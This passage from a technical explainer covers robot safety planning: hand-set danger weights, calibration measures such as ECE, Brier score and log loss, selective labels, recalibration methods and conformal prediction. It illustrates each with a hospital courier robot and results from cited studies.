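Tayal and Nambi partly determine the priorities by setting weights by hand. A vision-language model scores each camera image for danger on several questions. For the car and the small robot, touching an obstacle and being close to one each have a weight of 5, heading towards one has 4, and lack of room to manoeuvre has 3. An obstacle hidden from view has the lowest weight, 2, and the courier's main hazard at the doorway would fall into this category.

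Another test replaced these graded scores with +1 for a safe moment and −5 for a collision. The small robot's safety cost fell from 6.90 to 2.80, but its success rate also fell, from 54% to 31%. Both numbers fell for the arm too. But for the robot fetching an object, success rose to 60% and the safety cost rose to 7.14. A designer therefore can't predict a robot's priorities from the size of the penalty alone.

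After training, people can't read the ranking directly from the network, so they have to infer it from tests. Changing it usually means more training. The critic also needs enough experience of situations close to danger, which Tayal and Nambi say is hard to ensure when unsafe events are very rare. The courier would have this problem because it almost never hits anyone.

### Fixed public rankings or rankings that vary

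People who live and work around robots have good reason to want one fixed, public ranking of priorities. Someone stepping out of a hospital room can't tell whether a courier robot is in "backlogged" mode. If safety ranks lower when the hospital is busy, managers also have an incentive to declare a backlog every day.

Wongpiromsarn suggests that a regulator could write a rulebook for judging drives afterwards, and that designers could add risk measures so that a car can use the same rules to plan. An investigator could then trace a choice back to the rule that determined it. The risk measure and the threshold would have to be public as well as the order of the rules, because the car passing the pedestrians chose different manoeuvres under the same order depending on them.

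The argument for varying the ranking is that no single order suits every situation. On a motorway with a limit of 65 miles an hour where most people drive at 80, either obeying the limit or keeping up with traffic may increase the risk of a crash. A ranking that always puts the speed limit first could be more dangerous there than on an empty road.

Often, though, a robot should keep the same ranking and apply it to the facts of each situation. If the aim is to avoid crashes, the car can estimate which speed is safer on each road. The warehouse robots need different rankings partly because their designers treat every entry into a human zone as equally bad, whether or not anyone is there. If the designers used the probability of hitting someone instead, a robot could cross an empty zone during a backlog without ranking people last.

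The order of some aims depends on context. Quiet may matter more than delivery time at night, and less during the day. The hospital could let that order change between modes while keeping the same limit on the probability of a strike in all of them. It should also record who or what selected the mode, so that staff can challenge a backlog that never ends.

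## Checking whether risk estimates match what happens

A planner's estimates are calibrated if events happen as often as the estimates imply. When the courier estimates a 1% chance that a person is behind the doorway, someone should be there on about 1 in 100 such deliveries. Calibration doesn't guarantee that a courier is useful, and a courier can have a perfect safety record without it.

Suppose one courier has no microphones and estimates a 1% risk on every delivery, while another listens and estimates 16.8% after voices and 0.41% after silence. If the earlier figures are right, both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second can distinguish a risky delivery from an ordinary one. *Calibeating* (2022) makes the same point with two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One forecasts 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry ones, while the other forecasts 50% every day. Both are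 calibrated, but the constant 50% forecast doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

A model can also rank situations well by risk but give them the wrong probabilities. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, trained a network to predict a simulated robot's collisions, with and without a training term for calibration. Given one case that ended in a collision and one that didn't, the network assigned the higher risk to the collision 88% of the time with the term and 87% without it. But the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 4 percentage points with the term and 14 without it. A robot can pick the safest of several actions from a good ranking alone, but it needs accurate probabilities to keep collision risk below a limit such as 1%.

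A robot can be cautious without estimating risk accurately. For example, a courier robot that puts the chance of hitting someone at 50% on every full-speed pass, and therefore stays parked, never hits anyone, even though its estimate is 5,000 times too high.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To draw a reliability diagram, an engineer sorts a robot's predictions into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and plots each bin as a point. The horizontal axis shows the average predicted probability, and the vertical axis shows the share of cases in which the event happened. Calibrated predictions lie on the diagonal. The robot overestimates the risk in bins whose points fall below the diagonal and underestimates it in bins whose points fall above.

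*CoSel* (2026) compares predicted and observed contacts for a driving planner, using 15 constant-speed paths in each of 5,962 recorded frames. With both the car's own sensors and roadside sensors, a predicted risk of 35% corresponded to contact in 24% of cases, and 75% corresponded to 57%, so the planner's 30% limit allowed a real risk of only about 20%. Errors at the low end of the scale were more dangerous, because with the car's own sensors alone, 7.1% of the paths with a predicted risk of zero hit another road user.

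Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal:

ECE = Σ<sub>b</sub> (n<sub>b</sub> / n) · |ȳ<sub>b</sub> − p̄<sub>b</sub>|

Here n<sub>b</sub> is the number of predictions in bin *b*, n is the total, p̄<sub>b</sub> is the average prediction in the bin and ȳ<sub>b</sub> is the observed frequency. Because the ECE averages over bins, it can hide the errors that matter most. When the *CoSel* planner also used roadside sensors and other vehicles' plans, the share of "zero-risk" paths on which the vehicle hit someone fell from 7.1% to 2.4%, but the ECE rose slightly, from 0.074 to 0.079.

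The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With 15 bins of equal width, the first runs from 0 to 6.7% and contains every strike probability in the courier's table. Suppose the courier passes two doorways equally often, and the real chance of a strike is 2 in 10,000 at one and zero at the other. If the planner swaps the two probabilities, the ECE is still zero, because the errors cancel within the bin. Bins with equal numbers of predictions, which Zhong and colleagues use, can separate the doorways, but each bin then needs tens of thousands of passes before it contains more than a few strikes.

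### The Brier score and log loss

Two other measures score every prediction separately, so they need no bins. If p<sub>i</sub> is the predicted probability and y<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise, they are

Brier score = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> (p<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>)²

log loss = −(1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> [ y<sub>i</sub> ln p<sub>i</sub> + (1 − y<sub>i</sub>) ln(1 − p<sub>i</sub>) ]

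Lower is better for both. They are proper scores, which means that a forecaster can expect the best result by stating the true probability. For the Brier score, the proof takes one line. If the true probability is *q*, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, and (*p* − *q*)² is zero only when *p* equals *q*. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) reaches the same result by differentiating the expected score.

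The Brier score also reflects how informative the predictions are. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives a decomposition that dates from 1973:

Brier score = Σ<sub>b</sub> (n<sub>b</sub>/n)(p̄<sub>b</sub> − ȳ<sub>b</sub>)² − Σ<sub>b</sub> (n<sub>b</sub>/n)(ȳ<sub>b</sub> − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The first term measures miscalibration. The second, called resolution, measures how far the frequencies in the bins differ from the overall rate ȳ. For predicting whether someone is behind the doorway, both couriers have a first term of zero and a last term of 0.0099. Listening raises resolution from zero to 0.0009, so the courier with microphones scores 0.0090 and the one without scores 0.0099.

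### Rare harms

Suppose the real chance of a strike is 3 in 10,000 and the planner's estimate is 1 in 10,000. The expected Brier penalty for this threefold error is 0.0002², or 4 in 100 million. The expected log-loss penalty is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≈ 0.00013

or about 1.3 in 10,000. The two scores use different scales, so it is fairer to compare each penalty with the score that even a perfect forecaster would get. The Brier penalty is about 1/7,500 of that score, and the log-loss penalty is about 1/21.

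The Brier score barely separates two probabilities that are both close to zero because it depends on the difference between them, while log loss depends mainly on their ratio. In 30,000 passes, the courier should have about nine strikes, a rate of 3 in 10,000. Compared with that correct estimate, its estimate of 1 in 10,000 raises the log loss by ln 3, or about 1.1, for each strike and lowers it by 0.0002 for each pass without one. These changes add 9.9 and subtract 6.0, so the total log loss is 3.9 higher. The total Brier score is only 0.0012 higher, because the strikes add 0.0036 and the other passes subtract 0.0024.

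*The problem with the Brier score* concludes that people should not use this score to compare forecasts of extreme events, because it encourages probabilities that are too small. If the true risk is 3 in 10,000, for example, an estimate of zero has a penalty of 9 in 100 million, while an estimate of 7 in 10,000 has a penalty of 16 in 100 million. Calling a strike impossible therefore scores better than overestimating its probability by a factor of 2.3. Under log loss, an estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty if even one strike happens, but one wrongly recorded strike could ruin the score of a good model. Programmers often set a minimum probability to prevent this, and the score then depends partly on the minimum they chose.

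Averaging scores across rare and common events can hide poor forecasts of the rare ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts all the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the others gets a Brier score of about 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but does moderately well on the others gets about 0.1, and lower scores are better. The paper recommends reporting the Brier score, log loss and calibration together.

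Log loss makes the threefold error easier to see in the expected score, but it can't make up for missing strikes. Even at a true rate of 3 in 10,000, there is a 20% chance of at most one strike in 10,000 passes, and both scores would then favour the wrong estimate. After 30,000 passes, the chance that both favour it is still about 12%. (The 3/n rule runs into the same shortage of data.)

The more common events in the chain leading to a strike are easier to check. For example, checking the room 1,000 times would show whether someone is there 3% of the time rather than 1%. Another way to get enough data is to define "collision" loosely enough that collisions are common, as in one simulated corridor experiment.

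### Distorted uncertainty in a crowded corridor

Serfling and colleagues simulated a robot driving 36 metres along a featureless corridor while people walked along and across it. Its planner received two estimates of uncertainty, one for the robot's own position and one for people's paths over the next two seconds. The researchers made each estimate either too small (overconfident) or too large (underconfident).

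For the robot's position, they changed the software's assumed motion noise from the default of 0.2 to 0.001 or 0.4. For people's paths, they changed the initial variance from 0.01 to 0.0001 or 0.05. The underconfident version also multiplied the variance by 1.2 at each prediction step. If applied at every one of the 40 steps, this would multiply the variance by nearly 1,500.

At every step, they compared the predicted probability of a collision with what happened next. A "collision" meant that the centres of the robot and a person were less than 0.8 metres apart. They used the average predicted risk, the Brier score and log loss, with at least 100 runs per setting. These are the results for the densest crowd:

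| Paths | Position | Reached goal | Travel time | Predicted risk | Steps in collision | Brier score | Log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overconfident | Overconfident | 88% | 47.3 s | 0.09% | 4.8% | 0.047 | 1.04 |
| Overconfident | Underconfident | 47% | 46.7 s | 0.04% | 5.3% | 0.053 | 1.16 |
| Underconfident | Overconfident | 95% | 56.9 s | 1.59% | 4.1% | 0.035 | 0.13 |
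| Underconfident | Underconfident | 67% | 47.1 s | 0.76% | 4.8% | 0.045 | 0.20 |

For overconfident paths, the planner predicted a risk below 0.1%, but the robot was too close to someone about 5% of the time. A planner that ignored its sensors and always predicted 4.8% would have had a log loss of about 0.19 in the first row, less than a fifth of the planner's actual log loss. The problem is barely visible in the Brier score, which was 0.047 for the planner and would have been 0.046 for the constant prediction.

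The robot was slowest, but reached its goal most often, when its path estimates were underconfident and its position estimates were overconfident. In the medium crowd it took 62.6 seconds, compared with 44 to 46 seconds under the other confidence settings. Serfling and colleagues call this freezing, though the robot nearly always reached its goal.

Making the position estimate underconfident as well halved the predicted risk. The robot sped up from 0.72 to 0.80 metres per second, and its success rate fell from 95% to 67%. The researchers attribute this to probability dilution, in which greater uncertainty lowers the predicted risk. The first two rows support this explanation, since a less confident position estimate also lowered the success rate there, from 88% to 47%.

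The labels can mislead, however, because they describe the planner's inputs, not its final risk estimate. The predicted risk was lower than the observed collision rate in all 12 settings, including those where both inputs were underconfident. An engineer who saw only that the inputs were too uncertain might wrongly conclude that the planner's risk estimates were too high.

The results are harder to interpret because the averages include only runs in which the robot reached its goal. The second row therefore leaves out more than half of the runs, perhaps including the worst ones. The paper is also inconsistent about the planner's limit. One formula caps the probability of a collision at 5%, but another allows up to 95%.

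### Calibrated modules in a miscalibrated system

Different teams often build the parts of a robot's software and test them separately. *Marginal Calibration Does Not Compose* (Baral, 2026) shows that every part can pass its own calibration test while the whole system fails.

Suppose one module estimates a person's position with an error e<sub>p</sub>, and another estimates their velocity with an error e<sub>v</sub>. Both errors average zero. To predict where the person will be in *H* seconds, the planner adds *H* times the velocity to the position, so the error in its prediction is e<sub>p</sub> + He<sub>v</sub>. The variance is the average of the square:

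E[(e<sub>p</sub> + He<sub>v</sub>)²] = E[e<sub>p</sub>²] + H² E[e<sub>v</sub>²] + 2H E[e<sub>p</sub>e<sub>v</sub>]

The first two averages are the modules' own variances, σ<sub>p</sub>² and σ<sub>v</sub>². The third is ρσ<sub>p</sub>σ<sub>v</sub>, where ρ is the correlation between the errors. This gives

σ<sub>H</sub>² = σ<sub>p</sub>² + H²σ<sub>v</sub>² + 2Hρσ<sub>p</sub>σ<sub>v</sub>

A planner that assumes independent errors leaves out the last term. Baral used standard deviations of 0.3 metres for position and 0.2 metres per second for velocity, and looked 3 seconds ahead. Without the last term, the variance is 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45, which gives a standard deviation of 0.67 metres. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the last term adds 0.324 and the true standard deviation is 0.88 metres. The planner's 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.67 = 1.31 metres each way. This is 1.49 true standard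 deviations, so the interval contains the person 86.5% of the time.

The courier could have this problem if a blurred image made a person appear farther away and approaching more slowly than they really were. Both errors would make the planner overestimate how much room the courier would have three seconds later.

Testing each module more thoroughly would not help. With a correlation of −0.9, the modules' reported uncertainties are the same, but the same interval contains the person 99.98% of the time. Any rule that uses only the separate uncertainties gives the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one.

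Baral then simulated a robot crossing the path of a moving obstacle, with 30,000 trials for each setting. The robot stopped whenever its predicted risk reached 5%.

| Correlation | Collisions per 10,000, correlation ignored | Collisions per 10,000, correlation known | Steps stopped, ignored | Steps stopped, known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 39.7 | 8.7 | 12.4 | 14.9 |
| 0 | 25.7 | 25.7 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
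| −0.9 | 1.7 | 164.0 | 10.9 | 6.7 |

In the top row, ignoring the correlation made collisions 4.6 times as frequent, although the Brier score for predicted conflicts rose only from 0.115 to 0.118. In the bottom row, the planner with the worse estimates had about a hundredth as many collisions, because it overestimated the risk and stopped more. If 164 collisions are too many, the designer should lower the 5% limit rather than leave the error in place, because the same error causes extra collisions when the correlation is positive.

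Engineers can correct the estimate by recording both modules' errors at the same moments and measuring their correlation. With 250 pairs of errors, the coverage of the 95% interval came within two percentage points of its target in over 92% of repeated attempts, and with 1,000 pairs it did so in nearly all of them. Without any pairs, the planner can use the worst-case correlation. This gave 7.3 collisions per 10,000 in the top row's setting, but it made the robot stop for 14.3 steps instead of 6.7 in the bottom row's setting.

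The study covers two modules with Gaussian errors and a constant correlation, and the errors are redrawn every 0.2 seconds. In a real tracker, an error can last for several seconds, and the correlation may change with the lighting. Baral therefore claims to have shown how the problem arises, but not how large it is in real robots.

### Outcomes the robot never sees

If the courier takes the detour whenever it detects voices, it collects no data on whether passing the doorway would have ended in a strike. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes the general problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Medical researchers have long called a version of it verification bias, which can arise when doctors give the definitive test to only some patients.

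In the earlier case of the radio next door, someone is there on only 4.8% of the deliveries with voices, not the estimated 16.8%. A slow pass would then be within the hospital's limit of 5 in 100,000, but the courier keeps taking the detour, so a record of strikes can't reveal the overestimate. If the estimate were too low instead, the courier would pass the doorway and eventually hit people. A hospital that relied on strikes alone would learn of that error only through the injuries.

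Selective records can also make good estimates look bad. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) tests a perfectly calibrated model on incomplete records. The model seems to overestimate risk when the records contain too high a share of cases without the event, and to underestimate it when that share is too low. Weighting the recorded cases restores the correct calibration curve. For example, if staff log every near miss but only one uneventful pass in ten, each logged uneventful pass should count ten times. Weighting cannot make up for passes that the courier never makes, because there are no records of them to weight.

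More data of the same kind won't settle the question either. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) calculates the range of risks compatible with the records, given a limit Γ on the factor by which the odds can differ between seen and unseen cases. Suppose someone steps out on 1% of the passes the courier makes. If Γ is 5, the chance of someone stepping out on the passes it avoids could be anywhere from 0.2% to 4.8%. The records can't show whether 5 is the right limit, so somebody has to justify it from other knowledge.

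Recovering a few well-chosen outcomes reduces uncertainty much more than recovering random ones. In Mansouri's test on loan data, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty when the method chose them, compared with 16% when they were chosen at random. The courier's hospital could put a sensor behind the door and record who was there whenever the courier took the detour. That would test the 16.8% figure without endangering anyone, though it wouldn't show what those people would have done if the courier had come past.

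A robot can collect the missing outcomes itself when contact is harmless. The drone and radio-controlled car in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017) moved slowly in unfamiliar places so that early collisions did little damage, and sped up as their estimates became more certain. A courier robot could practise this way with padded dummies, but not with patients.

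Acting on a correct estimate can also make it look wrong. After the courier hears voices, a full-speed pass has about a 17 in 10,000 chance of a strike. If the courier slows down in response, the actual rate is 1.7 in 10,000, and an engineer who compared the two would think the estimate was ten times too high. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for medical models. In the paper's setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for their decisions, because it has not changed any outcomes.

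They also describe how a harmful model can appear to succeed. In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy only to the patients whom a model expects to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Patients with these tumours no longer get it and die sooner, as the model predicted, so its predictions separate the two groups even better than before.

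The courier's planner estimates the risk of each action separately, so engineers can avoid the first confusion by comparing its estimate for slow passes with what happens on them. The estimate for full speed still goes untested whenever the courier slows down.

### Recalibrating the final estimate

Recalibration leaves the robot's model alone and corrects its output, using cases where the outcome is known. Temperature scaling, the simplest method, divides the logarithm of the odds by a number *T*:

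ln( p′ / (1 − p′) ) = (1/T) · ln( p / (1 − p) )

With a *T* of 2, an estimate of 99% becomes about 91%. The ranking of the estimates stays the same. On 1,000 of Zhong and colleagues' predictions, temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 0.072 to 0.052 and the Brier score from 0.093 to 0.079.

Temperature scaling suits a model whose estimates are too close to both 0% and 100%. It can be a poor choice for rare harms, because a *T* above 1 moves every estimate towards 50%. With a *T* of 2, an estimate of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 1 in 100. Platt scaling can avoid this because it also adds a constant to the log odds. Isotonic regression is more flexible still. It sorts cases by their original score and fits a series of steps that never go down, so each range of scores gets the frequency observed in it. It needs more data, and a step that contains no strikes gets a probability of zero.

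*When to Act* (2026) compares these methods for an assistive robot that predicts what a person intends to do. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.071 with temperature scaling, 0.085 with Platt scaling and 0.039 with isotonic regression. Prediction accuracy was about the same with each. Isotonic regression corrected only the probability of the most likely intention, which was the only probability the robot's controller used.

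Baral's result suggests recalibrating the number the planner uses after all the modules have contributed to it. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) does this for a system that predicts whether a car will change lanes, correcting the belief after the system has combined successive observations by Bayes' rule. All three recalibration methods tested reduced the calibration error, and isotonic regression reduced it most.

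Recalibration can greatly improve estimates of collision risk. *TRACE* (Lyu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated robot that follows a particular person among similar-looking people. A network scores the risk of a collision at every step. Its average score was between 0.36 and 0.39, although only 1.6% of steps came within 20 steps of a collision. The researchers fitted an isotonic regression to the scores from one set of runs and applied it to four others. The ECE fell from about 0.36 to about 0.001, and the Brier score fell from 0.20 to 0.015. A raw score of 0.868 corresponded to a risk of 11.2%.

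Most of that improvement came from lowering the average risk estimate. Always predicting 1.6% would have given a Brier score of about 0.016, barely worse than the recalibrated network's. All five sets of runs used the same 1,380 scenes, so the test doesn't show how well the correction would work in a new building.

Lyu and colleagues made the robot safer without the correction by having it slow down whenever the raw score reached 0.868, a threshold they had chosen by testing. This lowered the share of runs that ended in a collision from 13.8% to 9.8%. A threshold like this works as long as the scores rank situations well by risk, but the courier's planner needs accurate probabilities because it multiplies its estimate by the penalty assigned to a strike or compares it with a limit.

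On a physical robot, the gains from recalibration have varied. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, predicted from camera images whether a small racing car would stay in its lane. Recalibration lowered the ECE from 0.28 to 0.07 for one network predicting 90 frames ahead, but only from 0.21 to 0.20 for another predicting 60 frames ahead.

### Logging near misses

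Recalibration requires data on outcomes, but the courier almost never hits anyone. Engineers can get much more data, without waiting for an injury, by having the planner predict near misses too. Suppose it predicts that the courier will come within 20 cm of someone on 25 of 10,000 passes. If this happens on 75, chance is not a plausible explanation, and the engineers have found that the planner underestimates near misses by a factor of three.

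For every pass, the log should record the planner's risk estimate, the action it chose and the smallest gap between the courier and the person. A separate sensor, such as a camera on the corridor wall, should preferably measure the gap, because if the courier fails to detect someone, its own log will show an empty corridor instead of a near miss.

Good predictions of near misses still don't guarantee good predictions of strikes. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes studies that used extreme value theory to estimate collisions from near misses, with sensor data from automated vehicles in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. But *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns that such estimates depend heavily on the measure of a near miss. The hospital might therefore get different strike rates depending on whether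 it measures the smallest gap or the time left before contact.

### Checking again after conditions change

A correction fitted under one set of conditions can fail under another. Mao and colleagues tested networks that classify a robot's situation as safe or unsafe from an image. On normal images from a simulated racing car, the standard network classified 0.4% of unsafe situations as safe. On predicted future images that were very different from its training data, it classified 53% of them as safe. For the physical car, the figure rose from 2.7% to 18%.

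The network then adapted without any new labels. The software made altered copies of each image, for example by rotating it, and adjusted the network so that its answers for the copies agreed. This lowered the error on the unfamiliar images to 7% for the simulated car and 9% for the physical one. In a third task, balancing a pole, the error fell only from 22% to 17%. Answers that agree may all be wrong, so somebody still has to check a sample of them.

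A small software change can affect risk estimates in the same way as a move to a new building. In Lyu and colleagues' project, an update changed how one input to the risk network was calculated. The network itself was the same, but it now triggered a slowdown on 0.18% of steps instead of about 1.5%. Such a drop is easy to mistake for a sign that the robot has become safer, but here the researchers had to restore the old calculation.

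The amount of new data needed depends on what has changed. About 100 checks of the room would reveal that a busy clinic had opened behind the courier's doorway. If an update to the braking software triples the chance of hitting a person who steps out, engineers could need 300 days of strike records to detect the change, unless they test the brakes directly.

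## Conformal prediction: error bounds from held-out data

Recalibration brings a planner's probabilities closer to how often events actually happen, but it guarantees nothing about the next case. Conformal prediction uses a predictor's recorded errors to set a margin, and it guarantees that the next error will stay within that margin with a probability the designer chooses. The method works with any predictor and doesn't assume that the errors are Gaussian. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set it out in a 2005 book, and roboticists have since built it into many planners.

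### From recorded errors to a margin

Suppose the courier can see a person and predicts where they will be one second from now. The designer wants a circle around that prediction that misses the person at most a share δ of the time:

1. Set aside *n* recorded cases that nobody used to train the predictor.
2. Score each case by its error, here the distance between the predicted and the actual position.
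3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one with rank p = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Draw a circle with that radius around every new prediction.

Suppose 19 cases have these errors, in centimetres: 4, 6, 7, 9, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 18, 20, 22, 25, 27, 30, 34, 39, 46 and 71. For a 10% miss rate, the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the radius is 46 cm. For 5%, the rank is 19 and the radius is 71 cm. For 4%, the rank rounds up to 20, but there are only 19 errors, so the circle would have to be infinitely large and the courier could not move.

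The guarantee assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, which means that every order of the 20 cases is equally probable. Independent cases from the same source meet this condition. Given that, the proof is short:

1. The new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 among all n + 1 errors.
2. It is no larger than the *p*th smallest old error exactly when its own rank is at most *p*.
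3. The probability of that is p/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − δ because of the rounding up.

Ties can only raise the probability. The proof does not depend on how accurate the predictor is, so a bad predictor gets the same guarantee, but with a much larger circle.

### A guarantee of one in 10,000

The rank exists only if *n* is at least 1/δ − 1. If δ is 1 in 10,000, the courier therefore needs at least 9,999 cases, which it could record in 100 days. With exactly 9,999 cases, the margin is the largest error among them.

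The rule of three required 30,000 clean passes to support the same figure. The conformal guarantee requires fewer cases because it is an average over all the sets of cases the designer might have recorded. For the set actually recorded, there is a 37% chance that the true miss rate is above 1 in 10,000 and a 5% chance that it is above 3 in 10,000. To be 95% confident that a particular margin has a miss rate of at most 1 in 10,000, a designer needs to use the largest of about 30,000 errors, so conformal prediction doesn't solve the shortage of data.

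Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, tried a target of 1 in 10,000 for a robot arm working near a person. Their system predicts the positions of 13 of the person's joints at ten future moments and draws a sphere around each. They compared several ways of setting the size of the spheres on recorded human motion:

| How the size is set | Joint positions missed | Median volume |
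| --- | --- | --- |
| Assuming Gaussian errors | 68 in 10,000 | 0.011 m³ |
| Conformal, for each joint and moment separately | 1.6 in 10,000 | 0.090 m³ |
| Conformal, for the whole prediction at once | 0.01 in 10,000 | 0.413 m³ |
| Assuming people may move at 2 m/s in any direction | 0.05 in 10,000 | 0.686 m³ |

The Gaussian assumption missed its target by a factor of 68, which is a good reason to use recorded errors instead. The separate conformal spheres also missed slightly more often than they should have. One possible reason is that the calibration and test recordings came from different people, so the cases were not really exchangeable.

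A missed joint seldom leads to an injury, since the arm also has to be where it can hit the person. To estimate how often both happen, Thumm and colleagues replayed the failed predictions at 265 billion random positions around a simulated arm and found four dangerous contacts. From this they calculate, with 99.999% confidence, that there would be at most 0.95 dangerous failures per million hours. That is just inside the range for performance level d, though they point out that certification has other requirements, such as redundant hardware. The bound assumes a person is in the arm's path for 2.3 minutes of every hour. Someone who spent half of each hour there would be exposed 13 times as long, and the bound would presumably exceed the limit for level d.

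### Planning around the margin

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, put these circles inside a planner. If the robot has to stay 0.5 m from a pedestrian, the planner requires

distance to the predicted position ≥ 0.5 m + C<sub>τ</sub>

where C<sub>τ</sub> is the conformal radius for a prediction τ steps ahead. Whenever the pedestrian is inside the circle, the real distance is then at least 0.5 m.

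They give each of a trip's *T* steps a miss rate of δ/T, so by Boole's inequality the chance of a miss anywhere on the trip is at most δ. If the courier checks for a person 30 times on each pass and the hospital's chance constraint allows 5 misses in 100,000 passes, each check can miss at most 1 time in 600,000, so the designer needs 599,999 recorded passes, or more than 16 years of deliveries. Scoring each pass once, by its largest error at any check, reduces this to 19,999 passes, or 200 days, but a single radius then has to cover both the easy predictions and the hard ones, unless the designer first scales the errors by their usual size at each step.

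The circles grow as the planner looks further ahead, which can bring back the freezing robot problem. Lindemann and colleagues reduce this problem by replanning at every step with new predictions, but the guarantee holds only as long as the planner keeps finding a path. Like the overlap calculation, the method can't protect an undetected person behind the blind doorway.

Conformal prediction can also bound errors in a robot's model of its own motion. In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) plan with an approximate model, run the plans on the true system, and record the largest gap between the planned and actual paths in each run. They rank these gaps, then enlarge every obstacle and shrink the goal by the gap at the chosen rank. Any ordinary planner can solve the tightened problem. A courier robot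 whose wheels slip on a wet floor would keep further from the walls.

They calibrated on 100 simulated planning problems, so for a 90% target they took the 91st smallest gap. In the test with a small drone, about 55% of plans succeeded when the planner made no allowance for error in its model. With calibration, about 80% succeeded at a target of 30%, and all succeeded at a target of 90%. The planner found fewer plans as the target rose.

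The guarantee is an average over planning problems, including those where the planner finds no plan, and Natraj and colleagues stress that it is "not a per-task guarantee". If the planner found plans for only half of the problems, an overall failure rate of 10% could be 20% among the plans the robot carried out. The guarantee is also approximate in practice, because the gap should be the worst over every possible plan, but they tried ten per problem.

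### Robots that ask for help

Conformal prediction can also produce a list of plausible actions instead of a circle. Ren and colleagues introduced this in 2023 with KnowNo, a method for robots that take instructions through a language model. The model proposes several actions and scores each between 0 and 1. For each held-out instruction, the error is 1 minus the score of the known right action. If the error at the chosen rank is 0.7, the robot keeps every action that scores at least 0.3. It acts if only one remains and asks a person to choose if there are several.

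Suppose a nurse tells the courier to take a parcel to Dr Lee, and the hospital has two doctors of that name. If the model gives them scores of 0.5 and 0.4, both stay on the list and the courier asks which one. If the scores are 0.85 and 0.1, it sets off. The list is guaranteed to contain the right action for at least a fraction 1 − δ of instructions, so the robot acts correctly at least that often if people answer its questions correctly. But the number of questions isn't limited, and a robot with a poor model would ask about nearly every instruction. The guarantee also doesn't distinguish between delivering linen to the wrong office and delivering a drug to the wrong patient.

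**Conformal risk control** removes that last restriction. It bounds the average of any loss between 0 and 1, as long as the loss never rises when the designer makes a setting stricter. Let L<sub>i</sub>(λ) be the loss in recorded case *i* with the setting λ. The method picks the least strict λ for which

(Σ<sub>i</sub> L<sub>i</sub>(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the limit on the average loss. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the worst possible loss in the new case.

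### A damaged robot choosing a route

In *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*, Iqbal and Kumar (2026) use conformal risk control for robots that have to find out what they can still do after damage. They simulated a four-legged robot and a humanoid with weakened joints, extra weight and less grip. On each mission, the robot can take a direct route over three hazards (such as stairs), a mixed route with one hazard, or a long, easy detour. It can also decline the mission and ask for help.

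Testing a damaged robot on every hazard would cause the falls that the planner is supposed to prevent. Instead, the robot makes two short trial runs on easier ground, such as a gentle slope, and a model trained on 200 other damaged robots uses these runs to predict how it would manage on each hazard. When the model compared one successful and one failed crossing of hazardous ground, it gave the successful one the higher score 87% of the time for the four-legged robot and 86% for the humanoid. Trying every hazard four times predicted success about equally well, but caused 16 to 18 falls per robot, compared with fewer than 0.1 for the two trial runs.

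The planner multiplies the predicted chances of success along each route and takes the fastest route that scores at least 0.7 plus a margin. In the paper's illustration, the direct route scores 0.41, the mixed route 0.84 and the detour 0.97. With no margin, the robot takes the mixed route, and with a margin of 0.2 it takes the detour.

Conformal risk control sets the margin. A robot's loss is the share of its missions on which it picks a route whose measured success is below 0.7. With 100 calibration robots and a limit of 5%, the losses can total at most 4.05, an average of about 4%. A larger margin can make the planner switch to a worse route, so Iqbal and Kumar replace each loss with the robot's highest loss at that margin or any larger one.

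They compared this planner with a learned policy that scores the routes directly and can only accept its favourite or decline. Both used the same data and the same limits. The table gives the share of missions that each declined:

| Limit on wrong choices | Four-legged, policy | Four-legged, predicted outcomes | Humanoid, policy | Humanoid, predicted outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 8.7% | 6.9% | 32.4% | 22.3% |
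| 5% | 31.8% | 7.7% | 56.6% | 36.4% |
| 2% | 60.7% | 11.7% | 81.8% | 59.9% |

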